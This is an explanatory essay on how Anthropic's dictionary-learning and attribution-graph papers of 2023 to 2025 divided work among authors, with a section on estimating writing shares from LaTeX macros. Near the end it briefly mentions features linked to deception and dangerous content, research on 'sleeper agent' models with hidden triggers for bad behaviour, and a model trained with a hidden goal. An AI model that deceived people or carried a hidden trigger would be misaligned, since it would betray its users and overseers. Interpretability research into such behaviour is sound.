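# How Large Interpretability Projects Divided Their Work

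## What work goes into a large interpretability project, and how can outsiders tell who did it?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and a person cannot read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work backwards from the numbers to steps a person can follow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the goal as a full specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

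Published work on language models falls well short of that, offering only partial accounts of particular behaviours, and the teams behind the best-known accounts were large. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, 24 people signed *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. The same 27 people signed both *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, and its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues.

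### The basic terms

Single neurons are poor units for studying a model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that each stand for one recognisable concept or pattern. A direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. The definition of a feature is still unsettled. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as units that cannot be broken down further, and they warn that some may not match any human concept.

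*Dictionary learning* is the search for such features. It breaks a model's activity into a sparse combination of many learned features. If $\mathbf{x}$ is a snapshot of one layer's activity, with one number per neuron, the aim is to write

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is in the snapshot, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. "Sparse" means that almost all the $f_i$ are zero at any moment. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the activity from a few active features. Its training penalises both a poor rebuild and too much feature activity. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion snapshots from a layer of 512 neurons, and the resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Nobody picks the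 concepts in advance. A researcher looks afterwards at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label.

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point. To study how the model gets from one point to the next, researchers use a *transcoder*, a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The 2025 papers use a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose features can write to all later layers.

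Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers computed an *attribution graph*, a map whose arrows show which features influenced other features and the output on this prompt. Each arrow's weight is the activity of the sending feature times the strength of its connection on that prompt. The researchers then grouped related features by hand into *supernodes*, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The graph contained both the two-step route and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

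The graph describes a stand-in that the team built from transcoder features, and the real model may work differently. Researchers therefore test a claimed mechanism with *interventions*, in which they turn features up, down or off inside the real model. When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, activity in the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

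### The kinds of work, and what each one needs

Behind that two-line example lie five kinds of work, in an order that the researchers could not easily have changed.

| Work | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionaries | The model under study, a large sample of its activity, computing time | SAE or transcoder features |
| Building analysis tools and an interface | Trained features to display and connect | Feature pages, attribution graphs, code for interventions |
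| Investigating cases | Graphs, the interface, a prompt worth studying | Labels, supernodes, a claimed mechanism |
| Testing by intervention | The claimed mechanism and access to the original model | Evidence for or against the claim |
| Integrating the results | Tested results from several cases | One account, with a choice of examples and a statement of limits |

Much of the expense comes early. Ameisen and colleagues describe CLT training as a considerable expense that is justified by many later uses. Once the CLT is trained, studying a single case is quick by research standards. Lindsey and colleagues report that a practised reader can pick out the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation may take longer and many prompts yield nothing useful. A large team can therefore divide into separate case studies, because people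 who share a dictionary and an interface can each study a behaviour without building anything first.

Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use on their own and count the interface among their most important contributions. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The pruning procedure of Ameisen and colleagues typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People still read much of the graph by hand. The team sometimes started from automatic labels but trusted human labels more, and no automatic grouping method covered all the supernodes they needed.

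Later steps in the table also affect earlier ones. Dictionary training depends on people who read features, because no single number shows whether a dictionary is good. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for one, found nothing satisfactory, and had to combine rough indicators with human inspection. The people who train a dictionary therefore cannot simply finish it and hand it over to the people who read its features. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that oddities in particular cases will prompt better ways of decomposing a model.

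The order of steps matters more in testing. In the 2025 work, the researchers fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, so that they couldn't redraw the groups to fit the results. With the technique they used, some effects on features in earlier layers are bound to agree with the graph whatever the model does, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. Whoever judges the results has to know the technique well enough to recognize which effects were guaranteed.

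Integration comes last because some findings appear only when researchers compare many cases. After studying many graphs, the same team noticed circuits that seem to be on by default, including one that leads the model to decline a question unless features for a familiar name suppress it. Integration also includes choosing which cases to publish. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

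### The records, and their gaps

Outsiders can work out who did this work from a few kinds of record. The fullest is the *contribution statement*, the part of a paper where the authors say who did what. Bricken and colleagues group names by strand, under tooling and algorithms, analysis, writing, early experiments, support and leadership. A reader can match most of those strands to the table above. Integration is the hardest to match. The 2025 statements have separate headings for methodology, the graph interface and the case studies, but group writing with infrastructure and review.

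A statement like this is good evidence that a person took part in a strand of the work, but poor evidence of how much they did. In the 2023 statement, the team writes that it can hardly convey the effort two colleagues put into the algorithms. That statement also credits discarded work, which is unusual, by listing names under a heading for negative results. The 2025 statements have no such heading, so outsiders can't tell who spent weeks on prompts that led nowhere. A line crediting someone with leadership or drafting also doesn't show whose view prevailed when two authors read a graph differently.

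Even plain lists of names can be inconsistent. Bricken and colleagues list 24 people on their byline but 25 in the citation entry they supply, and they thank the extra person in the acknowledgements along with other colleagues who helped. Papers also credit some essential work to teams without naming individuals. Lindsey and colleagues thank whole teams at Anthropic for training the models they studied and running the computing cluster.

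A *core contributor* is an author whom the paper marks as having done a central share of the work. The mark helps distinguish authors within a paper but is nearly useless for comparisons between papers. The 2023 paper gives it to five of its 24 authors. In a later joint report by five organisations on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give it to 11 of 18. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire marks co-first authors separately from core contributors. These labels have no common threshold, and a person without one may still have done essential work.

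The joint report also has *section bylines*, names under the heading of each part, so a reader knows whom to ask about a given section. They probably show who wrote the section and answers for it, but not necessarily who ran the experiments. For example, one section with three named authors summarises replications by participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme, by the non-profit group EleutherAI and by Goodfire.

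Code repositories are useful because they record work as it happens, while contribution statements usually come at the end. A public change log can show who submitted which lines and when. It misses advice, design discussions and failed runs that nobody uploaded, and many small changes may amount to less than one good idea. It may also omit work done before the code became public. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, displays them and runs interventions, and its display comes from the original Anthropic papers. Its log could at best show who adapted that display for public use, not who first designed it. A release note may be more helpful for seeing the broad division of labour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits fellowship participants with leading the project, in collaboration with the organisation Decode Research.

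### A check from 1.6 million LaTeX files

Apart from code logs, all these records are self-reports by the authors. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, looked for traces that authors leave unintentionally. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets users define shorthand commands, or macros, mostly for equations. People reuse their macros from paper to paper. The researchers collected 1,600,627 source files, dated 1991 to 2023, from the preprint server arXiv and listed each author's past macros. They then credited each listed macro in a joint paper to every coauthor whose list included it. In one two-author paper they matched 40 macros to Lindner and 8 to Huber, which gave estimated writing shares of 5/6 and 1/6. The method produced estimates for 583,817 scientists across 730,914 papers.

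They checked the estimates against 469 self-reported contributions in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Of the people the macros identified as writers, 87 percent were listed as writers in the published statements (precision). Of the people listed as writers, the macros identified 71 percent (recall). Precision was 0.93 for *PNAS* but only 0.68 for *Nature*. A later version with a larger sample, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025), reports precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.69 on about 1,270 statements.

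These figures measure how closely the macros match contribution statements, not how reliable the statements are. Where the two disagree, the macros may have missed a junior author with no earlier papers, or the statement may have credited someone who wrote very little, and the comparison cannot show which happened. Pei and colleagues argue that statements are subjective and often settled by a senior author, but they did not measure this.

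Editing logs from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, could have broken the tie, because they record who typed the text. The researchers had logs for two papers, which gave them 14 author records. Pei and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.6 with the macro estimates (p < 0.05), while Yang and colleagues, also with 14 records from two papers, report an ordinary correlation of 0.50 (p = 0.07). These results are encouraging, but the samples are far too small to settle the question.

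The estimates show that first authors contribute most, with contributions declining down the list and rising again for the last author. The decline is steep in computer science but nearly absent in economics, where alphabetical order is customary. Both papers use this agreement with custom to check the macros, so it can hardly also serve as independent proof that author order is reliable. The more informative result is that first authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. A single ranking from most to least hides that difference, which matters here because framing and discussion are a large part of integration.

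It is doubtful that much of this applies to interpretability projects. Yang and colleagues analyzed author order only for teams of up to eight people, and the Anthropic teams were at least three times that size. The Anthropic teams also published their papers as interactive web pages, not as the kind of file the study examined. Their author order follows a different pattern too. The two 2025 papers list the same first six names in different orders, and both list the names in eighth to thirteenth place alphabetically. Most importantly, macros are evidence of who did the writing, especially of equations, so they would show little of the work of someone who spent months on training runs or the graph interface and left the mathematics to others.

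## How was the work divided in Anthropic's dictionary-learning papers of 2023 and 2024?

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues broke down the activity of a very weak one-layer language model they had trained for the purpose. Seven months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Twelve people co-wrote both papers, and both include detailed contribution statements, so outsiders can see how the group reorganised when it moved from a toy model to a commercial one.

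### The 2023 statement in numbers

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) divides its authors' work under sixteen headings. The table lists everyone named under each heading, including people who only helped. The counts for studying single features and running early experiments are minimums, because the paper introduces those names with "including". The drafting row leaves out the other authors, who all commented on and edited the draft.

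| Strand | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| General infrastructure | 7 | Templeton, Bricken, Henighan, Hume, Conerly, Lasenby, Wu |
| Autoencoder algorithms | 4 | Bricken, Templeton, Batson, Olah |
| Analysis tooling | 3 | Bricken, Templeton, Conerly |
| Interface | 3 | Chen, Carter, Bricken |
| Close study of single features | 7 | Olah, Batson, Henighan, Turner, Bricken, Templeton, Chen |
| Manual scoring | 2 | Turner, Jermyn |
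| Automated interpretability | 8 | Bricken, Anil, Denison, Askell, Kravec, Maxwell, Schiefer, Joseph |
| Feature splitting | 4 | Batson, Jermyn, Olah, Carter |
| Universality | 3 | Batson, Bricken, Henighan |
| "Finite state automata" | 1 | Olah |
| Drafting | 5 | Olah, Batson, Jermyn, Templeton, Bricken |
| Illustration | 4 | Olah, Batson, Jermyn, Carter |
| Early dictionary-learning experiments | 7 | Bricken, Templeton, Hume, Henighan, Jermyn, Batson, Olah |
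| Sparse architectures | 2 | Chen, Lasenby |
| Support | 4 | Tamkin, Nguyen, McLean, Burke |
| Leadership | 4 | Henighan, Hume, Carter, Olah |

All 24 authors appear in the table, half of them only once. Trenton Bricken has the most entries, with nine. Chris Olah has eight, Joshua Batson seven and Adly Templeton six, while Tom Henighan and Adam Jermyn have five each. These six people account for 40 of the 68 entries.

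The team marked Bricken, Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Brian Chen as core contributors. The marks don't track how many entries a person has or how senior they are. Chen has three entries and a mark, while Olah has eight and no mark, and Henighan led the project without one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is the 25th person in the paper's citation entry but has no line in the statement. His name may be there by mistake, but other authors copy such citations, and the reference list of the 2024 paper includes him.

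### Building the shared tools

The first four strands supplied the tools and data that everyone else used. Templeton, Bricken, Henighan and Tristan Hume built and maintained the basic framework. Templeton, working with Bricken and Tom Conerly, did the engineering that let experiments run on large numbers of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Robert Lasenby built the tools for training extremely small language models, and Yifan Wu imported the Pile, a public collection of text. The team preferred the Pile to Anthropic's own data because it made the experiments easier to reproduce.

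Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders for the project and argued for them while the team was also trying older dictionary-learning methods. He and Templeton then got them to work by trying different settings, changing the algorithm and finding out how much training data mattered. They used *neuron resampling* to deal with features that go dead during training, meaning that they stop activating on any input. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, this procedure identifies features that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. It resets each one to match an input that the autoencoder currently rebuilds badly, favouring the worst ones.

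Batson and Olah joined Bricken and Templeton in looking for a single measure of a dictionary's quality, but they didn't find one. One candidate was the total information needed to describe both the autoencoder's output and its remaining error. It failed because a run with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a much sparser one, and the scores generally didn't match how readable people found the features. The team instead used rougher signs, including how many features were alive and how often each was active. Templeton's automatic plots made it easier to compare experiments on these measures.

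Bricken and Templeton also wrote the tools that collect data for the feature pages, and Conerly made them much faster. Templeton added the tooling for large-scale *ablation*, in which the software sets a feature to zero and records how the model's predictions change. Chen built the interface where people read the results, with support from Shan Carter. It replaced a much earlier version by Bricken and eventually covered 90 dictionaries.

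### One claim, from training code to text

The team argued that feature A/1/3450, one of 4,096 in the main dictionary, stands for Arabic script. This claim is the clearest example of how these contributions fit together.

The work began with Wu's copy of the Pile and a small model trained on it. Bricken and Templeton's autoencoder split the model's activity into features, and Chen's interface displayed the texts on which each feature was active. From those texts, anyone could guess that feature A/1/3450 responded to Arabic, but confirming the guess took several more people.

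Olah developed plots that break a feature's activity down by how Arabic the text is. For each string $s$ the team computed a score,

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is high when the string is much likelier in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share depends on the strength of the activity. It is 25 percent when the feature is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5.

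A feature could pass that test and still miss most Arabic text, so Batson developed the sensitivity analysis. The feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score across 40 million tokens. A different Arabic feature accounted for some of the misses. In five random examples, it was active exactly where the first feature was inactive, on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the".

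The team then used Templeton's ablation tooling to test whether the model used the feature. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and, in one example, slightly better at predicting a full stop. Henighan visualised the opposite experiment, in which the team gave the model the numbers one to ten, held the feature at its highest observed value, and looked at how the continuation changed. They report that the change fitted the feature's label.

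Dictionary learning might still have merely rediscovered a single neuron that responded to Arabic. Nick Turner, Batson and Henighan explored how best to test for this. The neuron whose activity most resembled the Arabic feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Batson, with engineering support from Bricken and Henighan, also analysed whether the same feature appears in a second model with a different random starting point. It had a close match there, with a correlation of 0.91 in activity. The correlation between the two features' effects on the likelihood of each possible next token was only 0.23, probably because most tokens have nothing to do with Arabic and the small effects on them are noise.

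Olah, Batson and Jermyn drafted the text that reports all this. In all, more than ten authors contributed to the passage about this one feature. The statement does not record who first noticed the feature or which of the three drafted the passage. The team writes that it cherry-picked this feature and three others, for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), because simple rules can identify such text. Most features are more like one for text about fantasy games, which no simple rule could identify.

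### Scoring a random sample by hand

Bricken and colleagues relied on human judgement, which they trusted more than any metric they had, to find out whether ordinary features were also readable. Turner and Jermyn wrote a scoring rubric in which the scorer first interprets a feature from the texts on which it is active and the output tokens it makes more likely, and then gives points.

| What the scorer judges | Points |
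|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens do not fit, whether a gap in effect size separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These add up to 15, but the maximum is 14. A feature with full marks for its output tokens has no misfits, so it can't earn the extra point for separating them.

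The team wanted to address a weakness in its earlier work. Many neurons seem to represent one thing when a researcher reads only the texts that activate them most, but texts that activate them less reveal a mix of meanings. The team therefore divided each feature's activity, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly across them. It excluded 168 dead features and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

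Jermyn did all the scoring. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons blind, presumably without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though it called that threshold very subjective.

The gap between 12 and 0 is large enough that a somewhat harsher scorer would probably have reached the same conclusion, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Only one person scored the samples, so his scores can't be checked against anyone else's, and he had helped write both the rubric and the paper. Blinding may also have worked imperfectly, since he could have recognized a neuron from its jumble of unrelated texts. Because the work was slow, the sample was small, with between two and three intervals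 for each feature or neuron.

### What the automated pipeline added

Automated scoring made up for the small sample and the single scorer. Bricken, Cem Anil, Carson Denison and Amanda Askell built the scoring pipeline around Anthropic's model Claude 2, and Bricken ran the experiments. Their work drew on earlier explorations by Shauna Kravec and on infrastructure from Tim Maxwell, Nicholas Schiefer and Nicholas Joseph.

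Claude read 49 examples for a feature, most of them texts on which the feature was active, and wrote a short explanation. In a new session, it was given only this explanation and predicted how active the feature would be on 60 further snippets of nine tokens each. This gave 540 predictions to compare with the feature's real activity. Claude predicted the activity of features significantly better than that of neurons. In a separate test, it used the explanation to pick out the tokens that a feature makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

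Both results agree with Jermyn's scores. But a control experiment showed that the main automated score could be misleading. Templeton had made versions of the model with shuffled weights, which have learned nothing useful. When the team trained a dictionary on one of these and ran the same pipeline, the median score for predicting activity was *higher* than for the real model. The shuffled model's dictionary contained many features that were each active on one token, such as "span" or "file", which are trivially easy to explain and predict.

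People scoring by hand ranked the real model's features higher than the scrambled model's, partly because the rubric also gives points for output effects that make sense, and a scrambled model has none. Claude also scored at chance on the output-token test for the scrambled model. The pipeline could cover many more features than a person could, but the team needed other checks, including the slow manual scoring, to know what its score meant.

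### Case studies for one to four people

Once the dictionaries and interface were built, a few people could study a phenomenon by themselves. Batson, Jermyn and Olah analysed *feature splitting*, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row, and they concluded that it picks out base64 that decodes to readable text. Carter made two-dimensional maps in which related features like these form clusters.

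Batson analyzed *universality*, or whether features recur across models. His analysis covered far more than the Arabic example. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The work required a second model and a matching set of dictionaries, which may be why two people helped Batson with engineering.

Olah worked alone on what the team called "finite state automata", groups of features that trigger one another through the text the model writes. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, for example, one feature is active on the capitals and another on the underscores, and each makes the other's tokens more likely. His examples came mostly from the smallest dictionary, where the patterns are simplest. The credit line for this work lists no engineer, and he seems to have needed nothing beyond what already existed.

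The same tools also let Anthropic colleagues outside the project explore the features, at a "Feature Party". The acknowledgements name 18 colleagues who gave feedback and note that many of them took part in the party, but do not list the participants separately. Four of the 18 were also authors. One of the others, Emmanuel Ameisen, was an author of the 2024 paper and later the first author of *Circuit Tracing*. Such exploration can turn up features that nobody on the team was looking for, but it cannot replace Jermyn's random sample, because people naturally stop at whatever catches their attention.

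### Credit for what did not work

The part of the statement on negative results first describes early experiments in which at least seven people tried older methods and sparse autoencoders on toy problems and on small models that recognise handwritten digits. Much of this work was a search for a metric. The experiments also showed where the older methods struggled and led to several improvements in the algorithm.

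The team had hoped to avoid dictionary learning by training models in which very few neurons are active at once, so that each neuron would stand for one thing. Lasenby built infrastructure for such experiments. The clearest negative result came from Chen, who produced models in which neurons typically activated alone and found that these neurons still responded to unrelated things.

He also found a small example that explains why. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and the correct next token is different for each. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

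If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Chen found that training favours a neuron that mixes two features, even though nothing forces the model to mix them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a model's architecture would not produce fully readable language models, and that researchers should separate the features after training. Chen's finding therefore helped to settle the direction of the whole project. Without the credit line for it, a reader would probably know him only as the person who built the interface.

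### Who wrote and led in 2023

For the 2023 paper, Olah, Batson and Jermyn drafted the main text. Templeton and Bricken, who had done most of the algorithmic work, drafted the long appendix on training autoencoders. Batson and Olah managed the revisions after comments from inside and outside Anthropic. The three main drafters also did the analysis of feature splitting and made most of the diagrams with Carter, so the people who did most of the integration had done some of the analysis themselves.

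Henighan took over from Hume as project lead. Carter managed the team, and Olah gave general research guidance. No one was formally in charge of any section.

### What changed at 34 million features

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The largest was 256 times the size of the largest from 2023. The 2023 team had already estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and it expected much of the field's progress to depend on engineering.

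*4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, which summarizes a discussion among Anthropic researchers, explains that autoencoders for small models could run on a single graphics processor, while those for commercial models needed several, so somebody had to work out how to spread the parameters across the processors. Anthropic also published a separate post on the subject, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*.

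The contribution statement grew accordingly. The next table groups related strands from the two papers and counts each person once per row.

| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General and training infrastructure | 7 people | 12 people |
| Autoencoder research | 4 people | 7 people |
| Tools and interfaces for studying features | 5 people | 9 people |
| Judging how interpretable features are | 10 people, one of whom scored by hand | 8 people, with Claude 3 Opus scoring |
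| Methods for finding particular features | No separate strand | 9 people |
| Safety-relevant features | No separate strand | 8 people |
| Early experiments and negative results | 9 people | No separate strand |
| Drafting | 5 people | 10 people, by section |
| Leadership | 4 people | 6 people, including section leads |

Twelve of the 24 people who signed the 2023 paper also signed the 2024 paper, and 14 new authors joined them. The group apparently kept its main contributors and replaced nearly everyone who had come in for one job. Of the twelve people with more than one entry in the 2023 table, all except Lasenby signed the second paper. Of the twelve with a single entry, only Alex Tamkin did.

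Two newcomers to the 2024 project, Jonathan Marcus and Hoagy Cunningham, had given detailed comments on the 2023 paper as outside readers, and the acknowledgements list them separately from Anthropic colleagues. Cunningham had led a parallel investigation of sparse autoencoders, in which he and his collaborators had already studied features in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer of a model adds its output. The 2024 team needed to know whether dictionary learning would work on Sonnet's residual stream, and Cunningham tested this with help from Templeton.

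### Engineering becomes a set of specialties

A few people handled most of the infrastructure in 2023, but by 2024 this work was divided among several specialists. Templeton wrote the code that splits an autoencoder across several accelerator cards, and she and Conerly expanded the system that collects the model's activations. Marcus built a way to shuffle this enormous dataset so that each training batch would be properly mixed.

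Training had also become a long series of interdependent jobs. Conerly, Templeton and Henighan designed a system to manage them, Henighan made the prototype, and Marcus built the core of the version the team used. Marcus and Chen then developed a web page for tracking progress. With jobs of this size, the research could hardly have continued without this work, though it is not interpretability research in the ordinary sense.

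Some of the new credits are for routine work more than inventions. Conerly argued for regularly running a standard set of baseline autoencoders, so that everyone could compare an experiment against a control and catch accidental damage, and he and Marcus built the tools for it. Templeton and Conerly were also mainly responsible for fixing failed tests, and Templeton organised a code cleanup in which nine other people took part. Such chores probably go unmentioned in a project of four people, but with a dozen people changing the same code, one person's bug could spoil many other people's experiments.

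The team also continued its algorithmic research. In 2023 it had forced every feature's direction to have the same length. Bricken proposed dropping that rule and including the length in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty didn't include length, an autoencoder could reduce it just by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Conerly and Templeton confirmed that the change helped. Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan ran the scaling-law experiments, which showed how to divide a computing budget between more features and longer training.

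The list of core contributors changed as the work changed. The 2024 paper marks only Templeton and Conerly as core contributors, and both worked mainly on infrastructure and training. Conerly had a supporting role in 2023, with two entries and no mark. Lindsey, a newcomer in 2024, is not marked as a core contributor, despite appearing in nine of that paper's thirteen strands by the same method of counting.

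Templeton and colleagues found that about 2 percent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million. The team expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

### Handing judgement to a model

Jermyn's manual scoring would have been impractical at this size, so the new team had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable Anthropic model, rate how well a proposed label fits the text on which a feature is active. The model rated about 1,000 activations for each feature the team studied in detail, and people checked some of the ratings by hand. The two who wrote the 2023 rubric were both still involved, in different roles. Turner performed the analysis, with support from Lindsey and Templeton, while Jermyn and Olah gave guidance.

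Templeton and colleagues say they chose these features for their straightforward interpretations, so that automatic rating would be more reliable. That selection was a weakness, as it was with the Arabic example. For a fairer comparison, Bricken repeated the 2023 explain-and-predict test on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features again did significantly better. The team also inspected 50 of each by hand and reached the same conclusion. But the second paper has no equivalent of Jermyn's blind, numerical score, so its results depend more on trusting one model to judge another.

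### One person, one feature

The team also changed how it divided the close study of single features. In 2023, different people each supplied one kind of plot or test, and the team applied these to several features. In 2024, Craig Citro identified a feature for errors in code and led the investigation of it, with support and guidance from Batson.

The researchers tested what exactly the feature stood for. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero, so it did not just detect typing errors. When the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the fault.

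Citro was now responsible for the questions about this feature but still depended on many other people. Andy Jones had extended the infrastructure so that researchers could record activity and inject changes into the model. Lindsey had created the interface for turning features up and down, with help from Marcus. Jermyn drafted the diagrams, and Carter and Lindsey heavily improved them.

In another case study, Ameisen and Batson designed and analysed an example of the model reasoning in several steps, and Chen validated and extended it. Readers can't tell from many of the other credits in the statement whether a second person checked the result.

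### Finding features, and help from other teams

People can browse a dictionary of 4,096 features, but they need a way to search one with millions, and search became a separate part of the work. Lindsey pioneered using several prompts at once to find the features they share. Monte MacDiarmid developed ways to have Claude write suitable prompts and datasets. Adam Pearce and Cunningham looked for features close to a known one, and Batson, Ameisen, Chen and Citro explored methods that trace which features influenced an output.

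Some of these methods were used to search for features connected with deception, dangerous content, bias and other risks. Lindsey led the experiments that turned such features up or down. He also compared this approach with a simpler one that needs no dictionary and instead takes the difference in the model's activity between a few examples with the concept and a few without. In seven cases where a feature had worked, the simpler method did about as well in two and failed in five. The comparison favours features because of how the cases were chosen and because there were only a few examples for each concept, as the team partly acknowledges.

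Eight people found the safety-relevant features. Five of them (Tamkin, Esin Durmus, Francesco Mosconi, Daniel Freeman and Hume) have no other role in the statement. Most were probably specialists from elsewhere in Anthropic, though the paper does not list team membership, and Hume had led the earlier version of the dictionary-learning project. The evidence is stronger for MacDiarmid, who was the first author of Anthropic's 2024 work on detecting "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Tamkin was a coauthor of that work.

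The 2024 paper thanks other people outside the project who helped but were not listed as authors. Denison and Schiefer, both authors in 2023, helped with a dataset of unsafe code, along with Jesse Mu and Evan Hubinger. The largest such contribution was the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's pretraining and finetuning teams supplied. In 2023, the interpretability researchers had trained their own one-layer model. Claude 3 Sonnet was a far more interesting subject, but outsiders could no longer reproduce the work from public data. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots for reasons of safety and competition.

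### Writing by section

The writing of the 2024 paper was divided along the same lines as the research. Ten people wrote it, and the contribution statement lists who wrote each section. Chen, Ameisen and Batson, for example, wrote about features as steps in a computation, a topic all three had worked on. Templeton, the first author, has no writing credit. Lindsey wrote or co-wrote five of the eight parts and helped edit a sixth. Olah wrote the introduction, the discussion and the review of related work.

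A lead also coordinated each of the six main sections. Jermyn and Batson led two sections each, and Conerly and Henighan led one each. The role of section lead was new, but all four leads came from the 2023 team. Integration could now start within each section, before anyone had to fit the whole paper together. As in 2023, Henighan led the project, Carter managed the wider team and Olah gave research guidance.

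The contribution statement in "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) has no heading for failed work. The paper mentions that the group tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved the usual metrics but made the features less interpretable for unknown reasons. It does not name the people who ran those experiments, whereas the statement in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) might well have credited them.

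The second paper's citation entry also doesn't match its byline, but this time the entry has fewer names, 22 against the byline's 26. It omits Tamkin, Durmus, Hume and Mosconi, so anyone who copies it leaves out half of the people who found the safety-relevant features.

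## What did the authors of the 2025 attribution-graph papers build in common?

Anthropic published its two attribution-graph papers on 27 March 2025. Ten of their 27 authors had co-written the 2023 paper on dictionary learning, but the goal had moved from finding features to tracing how they affect one another. The team built one pipeline to do this, which starts with a trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and ends with a tested diagram of these interactions.

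### One project, two papers

Ameisen and colleagues set out to describe and validate the method and illustrate it with a few case studies, mostly on an 18-layer research model called 18L. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither paper explains why the team split the project.

The two papers also rely on different kinds of evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report average graph quality across 260 prompts and average results for some intervention tests across 20. Lindsey and colleagues present selected cases as existence proofs and refer readers to the methods paper for anything more systematic. They add that such qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, so they regard the results paper as more than an application of the methods paper.

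The two papers' credits look like those of a single project. Their contribution statements use the same headings, except that the results paper splits "Case Studies" into methods cases and biology cases, so it also credits work that appears in the methods paper. The methods paper thanks Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein for a model with a hidden goal, which only the results paper investigates.

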